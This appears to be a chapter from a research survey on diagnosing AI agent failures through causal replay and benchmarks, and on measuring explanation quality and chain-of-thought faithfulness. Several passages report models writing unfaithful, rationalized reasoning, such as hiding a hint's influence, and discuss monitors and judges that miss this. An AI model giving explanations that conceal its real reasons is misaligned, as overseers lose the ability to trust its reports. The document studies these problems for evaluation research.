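Replay tests a diagnosis against an outcome instead of a label: a step is changed, and the agent continues from there. But agents are unpredictable, and a different outcome may be due to chance. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. Restarting failed runs from scratch up to three times, with no diagnosis, also fixed 6.9% of them.

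The original fault can remain even when an agent's answer is accepted. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but they couldn't extract the weather records. On a rerun, they correctly answered 30%, but reported that they had relied on general historical patterns.

### Resampling a step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a structural causal model. Its basic intervention keeps everything before a step and has the agent decide again from there. Each intervention is repeated many times to account for chance. If the new runs fail less often than the original outcome would suggest, the step mattered.

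When an agent decides again at one step, it also decides again at every later step. If the refund agent repeats its order lookup, it may then open the right policy, which makes the lookup seem responsible for the failure. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect is clearly above zero, because that is the last point where a new decision could still make the run succeed. If the agent nearly always calculates $40 after reading the outdated policy, but often picks the right policy when it chooses again, the method selects the choice of policy.

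This rule picks one step, but some failures require errors at two. Suppose a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each independently goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. Resampling from the earlier step resamples both, which lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 9%, a total effect of 0.91. Resampling from the later step lowers it only to 30%, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61 because the later step's effect is counted twice.

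Shapley values, which SHAP also uses for input features, divide the total fairly. Keeping one recorded mistake raises the chance of failure from 9% to 30% if the agent repeats the other step, and from 30% to 100% if the other mistake also stays. Each step is credited with the average of these two increases, 0.21 and 0.70, which is 0.455, so the two shares add up to 0.91. In a simulated test with the same total, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about 0 for a third step that didn't matter.

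Shah validated the method only on simulated systems with known causes. The method also misses mistakes that an agent makes every time, because the agent repeats them when it decides again and no step shows an effect. To diagnose such a failure, someone has to supply a different action.

### Responsibility scores and minimal repairs

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model propose three corrected versions of each step. A step's responsibility score is 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. If several corrections work, the method keeps the one that changes least:

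Minimality = (m / L) × (1 − d / 2L)

Here m is the number of words or word pieces that match in the same position, L is the length of the longer version, and d is the difference in length. Changing "Refund $40 to the customer" to "Refund $30 to the customer" scores 4/5, or 0.8. Changing it to "Now refund $30 to the customer" scores 0, because the extra word shifts all the others.

The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (43%) in math, coding, web search and medical research. That figure probably overstates how often it found the cause. On the two sets of web search tasks, the agent didn't carry out the repairs, and a language model predicted their results instead. The prompts for writing repairs also included the reference answer. When it was removed, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on one of those sets and 6 on the other.

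There was also no control for luck. As in the unlearning test, more attempts make at least one accidental success more likely. If every attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding regardless of the correction, three attempts at each of ten steps give a 96% chance of finding at least one "responsible" step.

### ReplayRCA

Canale and Soulis (October 2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turned replay into a benchmark for the models that make diagnoses, and added the missing control. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they handle refunds, product recalls and stock. A program checks the final records, down to the cent. Scoring a diagnosis takes four steps:

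1. The diagnosing model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action.
2. The program restores the shop to its state just before that step. It repeats every earlier action and confirms that each result is identical to the original.
3. The program carries out the replacement, and the same agent continues on its own. This happens five times.
4. As a placebo, the program repeats the process five times with the agent's original action.

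Causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The placebo excludes successes that the agent would have achieved anyway by continuing again from that point. The program discards or shortens any free text in the replacement, so the diagnosing model can't send the agent advice.

In one run of 44 steps, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It failed because the required email was missing or incomplete. These are four of the 13 diagnoses:

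| Diagnosing model | Replacement action | Success with replacement | Success with original | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Send a different email (step 43) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Look up an order (step 34) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Look up a different order (step 34) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 (step 42) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

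When the agent repeated the original refund, it succeeded in three of five attempts, which was more often than with Gemini's correction. It succeeded less often when it repeated the original email, probably because it had already sent the faulty message by then. The control, in which the agent repeats its original action, therefore has to start from the same step as the replacement.

Five attempts are too few to judge a single diagnosis. If three of ten continuations succeed and the replacement makes no difference, there is still a one in six chance that all three successes will be in the same group of five, either with the replacement or without it. Averages over many runs are more reliable.

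### A best score but no ranking

The benchmark contains 62 failures. To include only failures that recurred, Canale and Soulis required that the agent fail at least two of three new attempts and succeed in at most one of five replays from its first irreversible action. Of the 13 models they tested, Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3.

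None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the scores don't establish a ranking. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Haiku scored +47.4, which would put it fourth. Canale and Soulis estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two strong models would take about 84 failures.

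Correcting for the placebo lowered the models' scores by 2 to 12 points and moved DeepSeek V4 Pro from fourth place to ninth. Repeating the agent's own action at random steps succeeded 27.7% of the time, but its score fell to about zero after the correction, as it should.

Canale and Soulis also made GPT-6.1 Sol choose the last step every time, and its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. They conclude that the last-step shortcut fails under replay. That is true of a rule that only names a step, because the score depends on what the replacement action does. But Sol still read each run and chose a suitable replacement, so +28.1 doesn't measure the shortcut alone.

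Each diagnosis also includes one to three sentences about what went wrong, but these don't affect the score. A model could describe the mistake incorrectly and still get full marks for a good replacement, so evaluators have to test the explanation's accuracy separately.

### Diagnosing afterwards and intervening live

In a second test, a model supervised the run as it happened. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could intervene only once. The supervisor didn't know whether the run would fail, and Canale and Soulis mixed in 25 runs that had succeeded. Four models took both tests on the same 62 failures:

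| Model | Causal repair afterwards | Causal repair live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

Only Sol's difference was significant. In 40% of the runs, Sol intervened at an earlier step than the one it later named when diagnosing the same run. Most of its live interventions made the agent read a document or an order and did not correct the pending action. The agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

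DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with downloadable weights, took only the live test. With 5 points deducted for each intervention, it scored +27.5 overall, close to Gemini's +29.1 and significantly better than Sol's +18.1. A company choosing a supervisor should therefore test candidates live, although a gap in one model doesn't show that the two abilities usually differ.

### A repair may not be the original cause

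The refund agent would have paid the right amount if someone had made it open the current policy or had replaced its $40 payment with one of $30. Replay gives both corrections full marks if the agent then finishes correctly. Canale and Soulis accept this because an operator mainly needs a correction that works. But an engineer who wants to prevent the next wrong refund needs to know that the agent relied on an outdated policy.

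To correct the payment, the diagnosing model must also work out the right amount. A high score may therefore partly reflect skill at the agent's job rather than understanding of the agent's mistake.

A real cause can also score zero. If the agent both paid the wrong amount and emailed the wrong customer, the run might still fail when only one of the mistakes is corrected. The but-for test has the same problem with overdetermination. Runs with three or more kinds of error had an average causal repair of only 13.4 points, and five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

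### When replay isn't possible

Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, point out that hidden information, irreversible actions and changing online services all limit replay, and that a text log isn't enough to restore these conditions. For example, an evaluator can't take back an email to a real customer and try a different one. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request it had answered in the original run. Shah used mock tools, and Canale and Soulis used a simulator, so neither study shows that replay works on a live business system.

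Replay also becomes harder to use as agents improve. Canale and Soulis searched a stronger agent's 210 first attempts at their tasks for recurring failures. They found three candidates, but the agent succeeded at least 60% of the time when these were replayed, so none qualified for the benchmark.

Without replay, an evaluator can still score whole runs with rubrics, which are fixed descriptions of good behaviour. Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-5 read the logs of 50 airline service runs and record which of six rubrics each run violated. They did not tell GPT-5 which runs had succeeded.

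| Violation | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the current state | 53% | 19% |
| Departing from the user's intent | 63% | 42% |
| Departing from the plan | 21% | 13% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 26% | 29% |
| Using a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |
| Failing to notice or recover from errors | 68% | 68% |

Losing track of the state was most strongly associated with failure. Judging by the reported percentages, this happened in 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although elsewhere the paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents often recover from it. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that these results are mainly correlational. For example, a difficult request could make an agent both lose track of the state and fail.

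When a run can be replayed, signs of trouble like these can help decide which steps to test. Luan and colleagues used rules and a model judge to flag steps with symptoms such as ignored constraints or repeated actions, then replayed each run from a flagged step with instructions for fixing the problem. A single repair attempt at a flagged step fixed 20.2% of failures, compared with 3.7% at a random step and 1.3% at the last step. Only the repairs at flagged steps used information about the symptoms, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right step.

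## Measuring what people gain from an explanation

A correct diagnosis of a failed run is of little use if the engineer who reads it can't act on it. Researchers can find out what people gain from an explanation by asking them, usually with a questionnaire, or by measuring how well they do a task. The results of the two methods often differ.

### The System Causability Scale

Software designers use the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire from 1986, to measure how easy a product is to use. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) adapts it into the System Causability Scale. The paper defines causability as the extent to which an explanation gives a user causal understanding with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular context. It distinguishes this from explainability, the technical matter of showing which parts of the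 input or model contributed to a result.

Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the total divided by 50. As an illustration, one doctor rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from facts such as age, cholesterol and smoking.

| Statement (shortened) | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|
| The data included all the known causal factors in enough detail | 3 |
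| I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| I could change the level of detail | 5 |
| I needed no support to understand the explanations | 5 |
| The explanations helped me understand causality | 5 |
| I could use the explanations with what I already know | 3 |
| I found no inconsistencies between explanations | 5 |
| Most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly | 3 |
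| I needed no further references, such as medical guidelines | 4 |
| I received the explanations promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The ratings add up to 43, so the score is 0.86. This is less impressive than it looks, because the lowest possible score is 0.2 and neutral ratings on every statement give 0.6. Agreeing always raises the score, so people who tend to agree with any statement will inflate it. The usability scale reduces this problem by mixing positive and negative statements.

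Only two of the ten statements mention causes, and neither tests what the user has understood. A customer who reads "I approved because the item was damaged" might strongly agree that it helped them understand causality, even if the agent approved the refund for another reason. The scale therefore measures whether people feel they understand the causes, although the definition of causability seems to require that they actually understand them.

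### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, state openly that their scale measures a feeling. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. After working with it, users rate eight statements from 1 to 5:

- I understand how the system works.
- The explanation is satisfying.
- It has enough detail.
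- It seems complete.
- It tells me how to use the system.
- It is useful to my goals.
- It shows me how accurate the system is.
- It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to.

Both scales cover understanding and detail. Holzinger's also covers causality, consistency and speed, while Hoffman's covers accuracy and trust, which matter more to someone deciding whether to follow the system's advice.

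Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations help users form a better mental model of the system, and that this leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They recommend measuring satisfaction, mental models, trust and performance separately.

Ratings of completeness are especially easy to misread. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), ratings of completeness, consistency, trust and overall satisfaction tended to rise and fall together, so each may partly reflect a general impression. Readers also can't see what an explanation leaves out. For example, they can't tell from the refund agent's sentence whether the agent also checked the delivery date.

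### Validation and recent use

Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of AI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They counted "useful but not essential" as agreement, yet average agreement still ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1, where the recommended minimum is 0.50. The answers were consistent across statements, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 out of 1.

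Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Scores on the eight statements can't total more than 40, so this test must have used a different version of the scale or scoring method. The bad explanations contained errors and irrelevant details, so the test doesn't show that the scale can detect subtler faults.

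The System Causability Scale began with even less validation, since its original paper reports only the one doctor's ratings. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated the scale into Italian and asked 15 experts which statements were necessary. The researchers dropped the statement about most people learning quickly, because only about half of the experts considered it necessary, and reworded three others. The Italian version therefore has nine statements and divides the total by 45. Five students also thought aloud while answering it, but nobody has tested whether people answer this version the same way at different times.

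Recent studies have often given the scales to small groups or used only some of the statements. In *EviGen* (2026), clinical reviewers rated three kinds of AI output using items from both scales and from related questionnaires. They rated their understanding of the explanations in the context of their work higher than their confidence in the system, with averages of 3.57 to 4.43 out of 5 for understanding and 2.43 to 3.29 for confidence.

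In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied 12 dermatology doctors and trainees diagnosing skin conditions and 104 other people playing blackjack, using the System Causability Scale. Participants received a model's advice and saw which recognizable features it had detected, such as the total value of a player's cards. This brought their choices closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy, and their trust was sometimes misplaced.

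### Empty explanations

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether satisfied users had learned anything. Their 189 participants chose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. In ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the right answer after choosing. One third also received a useful explanation, one third an empty one, and the rest none. For someone whose best age was 70, the useful explanation might be that the person would live long enough to benefit from waiting for larger monthly payments. The empty one was only that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits.

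Everyone then faced ten new scenarios without explanations. People who had received useful explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those who had received empty ones and 2.87 for those who had received none. The useful explanations were significantly better than the empty ones, but they were significantly better than no explanation only on another measure, the bonus people earned for accuracy. People's satisfaction with the agent was the same, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, whether its explanations were useful or empty.

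People who said that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), whereas satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). But people gave these ratings after a test that showed them the error in each choice, so they may just have been reporting how well they had done.

Shymanski and colleagues wrote their own satisfaction questions, so their result doesn't apply directly to either scale, but it does show why a scale needs to be checked against performance. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) includes such a check, comparing people's ratings of how predictable a system is with whether their predictions about it are correct.

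### Accuracy, errors and reliance

Researchers use several measures of what people can do with an explanation:

- Decision accuracy is the share of decisions that people get right.
- Error detection is the share of real errors that people notice. Localization is stricter and requires them to pick the step that contains the error.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct cases in which people report an error.
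- Time is how long people take to decide. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest counting how many practice cases people need before they reach a set standard.
- Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance.

Evaluators have to read these measures together. Suppose the refund agent gets 90 of 100 decisions right. A supervisor who accepts every decision has an accuracy of 90% but catches no errors. Another who corrects all ten errors but also overturns 15 correct decisions has an accuracy of 85%. Which supervisor is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Faster decisions are ambiguous too, since people may speed up because an explanation is clear or because they have stopped checking.

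Measuring reliance requires two rates: how often people follow the system's advice when it is right, and how often they follow it when it is wrong. An explanation that raises both by the same amount makes people more trusting but no better at telling good advice from bad. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that explanations should increase trust only where it is justified.

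### The preferred format and the most useful one

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (September 2026), Lim, Shin and Hong compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning. GPT-5 solved math, factual and logic problems in each format. They kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in every format, so that differences in correctness wouldn't affect the comparison. To test error detection, they planted one error in each of 42 solutions.

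The 50 participants, recruited through university classes, each saw three problems in all six formats. They looked for errors in one, identified important steps in another and rated their trust in the third. At the end, they chose the format they preferred overall.

| Format | Preferred by | False alarms | Planted errors located | Ease of understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
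| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Chain with the majority answer of five | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

The plan format was the most popular, but the plain chain of thought did best on every other measure in the table. Lim and colleagues conclude that more structure can make reasoning look more useful without helping people check it.

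These percentages come from small numbers. The plan format won by 13 votes to 11. Each person looked for errors in only one problem, so the false-alarm rates for the two formats are probably 5 of 26 and 2 of 26, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in locating errors, probably 12 of 21 against 21 of 22, is less likely to be chance. However, the researchers planted errors separately in each format, so the errors in one format may have been easier to spot. The safest conclusion is that the plan format was about as popular as the plain chain but worse for finding errors.

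Lim and colleagues also point out that participants most often chose the series of smaller questions as the best format for locating errors, although it had the most false alarms (reports of errors that weren't there). The participants were partly right, because they located 90.5% of the planted errors in that format, the second-highest rate.

### Evidence and explanations in fact-checking

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance directly. Each of 208 online participants assessed eight claims, including one that a windmill might never generate the energy it took to build. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict and its certainty in that verdict as a percentage, and participants could open the two documents behind the verdict. They had up to five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. The model was right about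 half of the claims.

One group read explanations of the verdict, and another read explanations of what made the model more or less certain. A control group saw only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
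| Helpfulness of explanations (out of 5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Across all groups, people used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Real explanations had no significant effect on reliance, but the groups that received them rated them slightly more useful (averaging 4.98 and 5.12 out of 7) than the control group rated its restatements (4.70).

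The explanations may still have been useful. People without them opened more of the documents, which may have made up for not having an explanation, so explanations might matter more where no evidence is available. The explanations may also have saved people some reading, and comparing the time spent on each claim would help to test this.

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people can also see the evidence. That is reasonable, but the study used only eight claims, and participants who chose to do more research had not necessarily recognized that a verdict was wrong. The figures on trust are also hard to interpret. The paper reports a correlation of 0.43 between trusting the system and using its verdicts overall, but negative correlations within all three groups, so one set of figures probably has the wrong sign.

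The clearest practical result is that 64% of participants in this study opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. Warren and colleagues suggest that showing the documents in the same window made checking easier.

### Why one measure can't stand in for another

The pension experiment contradicts the chain that Hoffman and colleagues proposed, because people were satisfied with explanations that taught them nothing. In other studies too, people's opinions did not match their performance. Explanations made human simulators much more confident but hardly more accurate. People watching a StarCraft agent predicted its actions better but did not trust it significantly more.

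Good performance doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. People learned a sound rule about when to claim from the useful pension explanations, and that rule would have helped them just as much if the system had reached its advice in another way. Lim and colleagues say they don't treat the written reasoning as a record of the model's computation. Their experiment measures how well people can check a text, whether or not it describes how the model produced the answer.

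The refund agents show that an explanation can have some of these qualities without the others. "I carefully checked your request against our policy" might satisfy a customer and be true, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the next decision. The full refund rule would let a supervisor predict every decision, but not identify which of the two agents had made it.

The wrong measure can therefore make a misleading explanation look good. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* warns that someone could win undeserved trust for a system by attributing its decision to an acceptable but irrelevant feature. Such an explanation might get excellent satisfaction ratings and, like the hot-weather explanation of the drowning forecasts, might even help users predict the system's decisions.

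An explanation nobody can use has arguably failed, however faithful it is. Hoffman and colleagues support this view by arguing that whether a statement is an explanation depends partly on what the user needs, already knows and wants to achieve. Lim and colleagues add that even faithful reasoning can make errors hard for people to find.

Faithfulness isn't enough, but a useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful. Sun treats faithfulness, usefulness and plausibility as complementary. Usefulness also depends on the reader. An engineer can use a record of activations that would mean nothing to a customer.

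The choice of measure should depend on what the reader has to decide. A fact-checker who can read the evidence mainly needs help reaching the right verdict, so performance may be the most important test. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model used race to refuse a loan needs a faithful explanation, and customer satisfaction and accurate predictions can't show that an explanation is faithful.

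## Testing the metrics themselves

An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model used race has to choose a faithfulness metric, and two metrics can give opposite results for the same explanation. It is hard to tell which result is right because nobody knows the true causes of most large models' answers. Méloux and colleagues got around this for explanations of internal computation by using systems whose structure they knew. Researchers who study written explanations have instead planted the reason for an answer, asked experts to label explanations, or chosen tasks in which a model must have taken certain steps.

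### Diagnosticity

Diagnosticity is how often a metric scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. Chan, Kong and Liang introduced it in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022). For a metric F and two explanations u and v:

D(F) = P(F(u) > F(v) | u is more faithful than v)

An evaluator estimates a metric's diagnosticity by averaging its points over many pairs, with 1 point for the right order, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for the wrong order. A metric that orders 60 of 100 pairs correctly and ties on 20 has a diagnosticity of 0.70. Random scores give 0.5 on average.

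The formula requires pairs in which one explanation is certainly more faithful than the other. For importance scores, Chan and colleagues used random scores as the unfaithful explanation in each pair. For written explanations, random words wouldn't work because they don't explain anything.

### Planting the reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create the pairs by changing what a model believes, a method they call Causal Diagnosticity. For example, they make one copy of a model believe that Rihanna is a researcher and another believe that she is a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both copies answer no, but for different reasons. For the first copy, "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" is not, so a good metric should score the first explanation higher. Like the two refund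 agents, the copies make the same decision in different ways, but here the researchers know the reasons because they planted them.

There are four tasks:

- Fact-checking uses questions like the one about Rihanna.
- Analogy asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to", with France and Tonga as options. One copy has received the false fact that Paris isn't the capital of France, so it has to rely on Paris being a French city.
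- Object counting asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. A copy that believes a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture still answers two.
- Multi-hop reasoning uses 200 questions that require several facts. The researchers change one fact in a way that leaves the answer the same.

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the new facts in the prompt and used prepared explanations, because the models' own explanations often failed to reflect those facts. They tested six metrics. Four are Lanham's tests, scored by how much the probability of the answer changes. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer. CC-SHAP, proposed by Parcalabescu and Frank, compares the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation. It appears twice in the table because it works for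 both chains of thought and post-hoc explanations. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen2.5 7B, then for Gemma 2 9B.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Cutting it short | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
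| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP (chain of thought) | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
| CC-SHAP (post-hoc) | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

The metric that replaces the reasoning with dots was the only one that did significantly better than chance on every task with both models. The others often did no better than chance.

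Simulatability's scores near 0.50 probably come from ties, since it records only whether a prediction was right. Lanham's tests had the same problem when the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed. Recording only this lowered the dots test's score for Qwen on fact-checking from 0.83 to 0.50. Simulatability's scores also provide little evidence about Normalized Simulatability Gain, which tests predictions about related questions instead of the same one.

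The dots test may succeed partly because of how the pairs work. Its score is the probability of the answer with the explanation minus the probability with dots in its place. The probability with dots is nearly the same for both explanations, so the comparison depends on which explanation makes the model more certain of its answer. Suppose a model that believes Rihanna is a researcher answers no with a probability of 95% after reading that she is a researcher, 85% after reading that she is a lawyer, and 60% after reading dots. The faithful explanation then scores 0.35 and the unfaithful one 0.25.

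So a metric can do well by detecting explanations that contradict what the model believes. It is harder to detect a reason that the model believes but didn't use, as when the model believes that copper conducts heat but chose its answer because "fire" and "burnt" often appear together. Only the analogy task comes close to testing this, because both copies believe that Paris is in France.

The planted facts worked worst on the analogy task. If an edit worked, the edited copy should usually assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This happened nearly always in fact-checking but less than half the time in the analogy task, probably because models have learned capital cities too well for the edits to override. CC-SHAP's analogy scores of 0.32 and 0.94 may therefore reflect failed edits as much as the metric itself.

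Causal Diagnosticity also can't test every metric. It supplies the explanations, which rules out the word-insertion and hint tests, where the model has to write a new explanation. It needs a score for each explanation, which rules out measures such as Phi-CCT that give one score for a whole dataset.

### Expert labels

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The questions covered logic, common misconceptions, math and biology. The experts first worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and checked each other's labels. The researchers discarded cases that remained unresolved. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is scaled here to a maximum of 100, was between 81.0 and 97.2. Those figures come after the discussions, so they don't show how often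 two experts would agree independently.

Shen and colleagues then compared the labels with the verdicts of eleven methods, including two simple baselines. The next table gives F1 scores, averaged here over the four subjects. F1 combines the share of unfaithful chains that a method catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect score is 100. The step judge is a model that checks each step, and the whole-chain judge assesses the chain of thought overall.

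| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40 | 40 | 26 | 23 |
| Adding mistakes | 57 | 47 | 35 | 40 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 51 | 40 | 27 | 46 |
| Paraphrasing | 45 | 33 | 41 | 39 |
| Removing steps | 40 | 34 | 31 | 40 |
| Step judge | 67 | 62 | 51 | 39 |
| Whole-chain judge | 74 | 71 | 57 | 47 |

On Qwen's math chains, six of the seven methods other than the judges and baselines had a lower F1 than they would have had by flagging every chain as unfaithful. The experts labelled 26% of these chains unfaithful, so flagging all of them would give a precision of 26%, a recall of 100%, and an F1 of 2 × 0.26 × 1 / (0.26 + 1), or 41.

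Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models are harder to check because their misleading reasoning is more sophisticated. The whole-chain judge's score fell from 74 for Llama to 47 for Gemini, but the score for random guessing also fell, from 40 to 23, probably because Gemini had fewer unfaithful chains to find. The judge's lead over guessing shrank by less, from 34 points to 24.

The labels may also be wrong. The experts couldn't observe the models' computation, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, most often skipped steps (24%) and one-sided explanations (20%). But a chain that skips a step may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, and a muddled chain may accurately report muddled reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings also applies here, because a fluent explanation of a computation that never happened would show none of these signs.

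### A metric that runs backwards

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reanalysed the released labels. It measured how often a method gives a randomly chosen unfaithful chain a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one, where guessing scores 0.5. Flagging every chain with a wrong answer scored 0.70, because 69% of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers, compared with 29% of the faithful ones. A method can therefore seem to detect unfaithfulness when it mostly detects mistakes. None of the metrics did significantly better than checking whether the answer was wrong, but a model judge did.

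The original paper's counts imply that only 52% of unfaithful chains had wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues also found that the codes for right and wrong answers were swapped in the documentation, which the benchmark's maintainers corrected in July 2026. The exact strength of the link is therefore uncertain.

The metric based on removing reasoning steps scored 0.35, well below chance. It averages how much the answer's probability changes when each step is missing, and treats a large change as a sign of faithfulness. But among chains with correct answers, the average change was larger for those the experts called unfaithful (0.41) than for those they called faithful (0.23). Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again without a missing step, whereas a rationalization needs all its steps to support the answer.

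The experts' labels don't fully explain this reversal, because it also appeared when the labels came from an experiment with hints. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B answered E to an algebra problem. When a hint pointed to the correct answer, B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and didn't mention the hint.

### Tasks with known steps

Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) used tasks that reveal which intermediate steps must have occurred, so they could judge a chain of thought without relying on how it reads. Angdembay and colleagues report that metrics based on altering the reasoning also scored below chance in that study.

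*Breaking the Chain* (2026) avoids the problem differently, by having the model fill in an intermediate structure that determines the right decision. The researchers first check whether the model's decision follows from what it wrote. But the model could reach the same decision directly from the question, without using the structure, so they also edit the structure and check whether the new decision follows from the edited version. The stricter score is the share of cases that pass both checks.

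For the refund agent, the structure could be a form with the values of D, L and M. If an evaluator changes only the damage value from 1 to 0, the rule still requires approval, so an agent that approves passes. If the evaluator also changes lateness to 0, the agent should refuse. Project Ariadne would have counted the approval in the first case as a violation. An evaluator who knows the rule can avoid that mistake, but few real tasks have a rule that determines every decision.

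### How reliable are model judges?

On FaithCoT-Bench, model judges agreed with the experts more than any other method did, but they had an advantage because they and the experts both read the text for visible faults. Both may therefore miss an influence that leaves no trace in the text.

Angdembay and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini as a judge, and it scored 0.78 overall. It scored 0.83 on chains with correct answers but only 0.68 on chains with wrong answers. Most of the unfaithful chains were in the second group. Mittal and Arike's judges also made mistakes, reporting errors in many complete solutions that had none.

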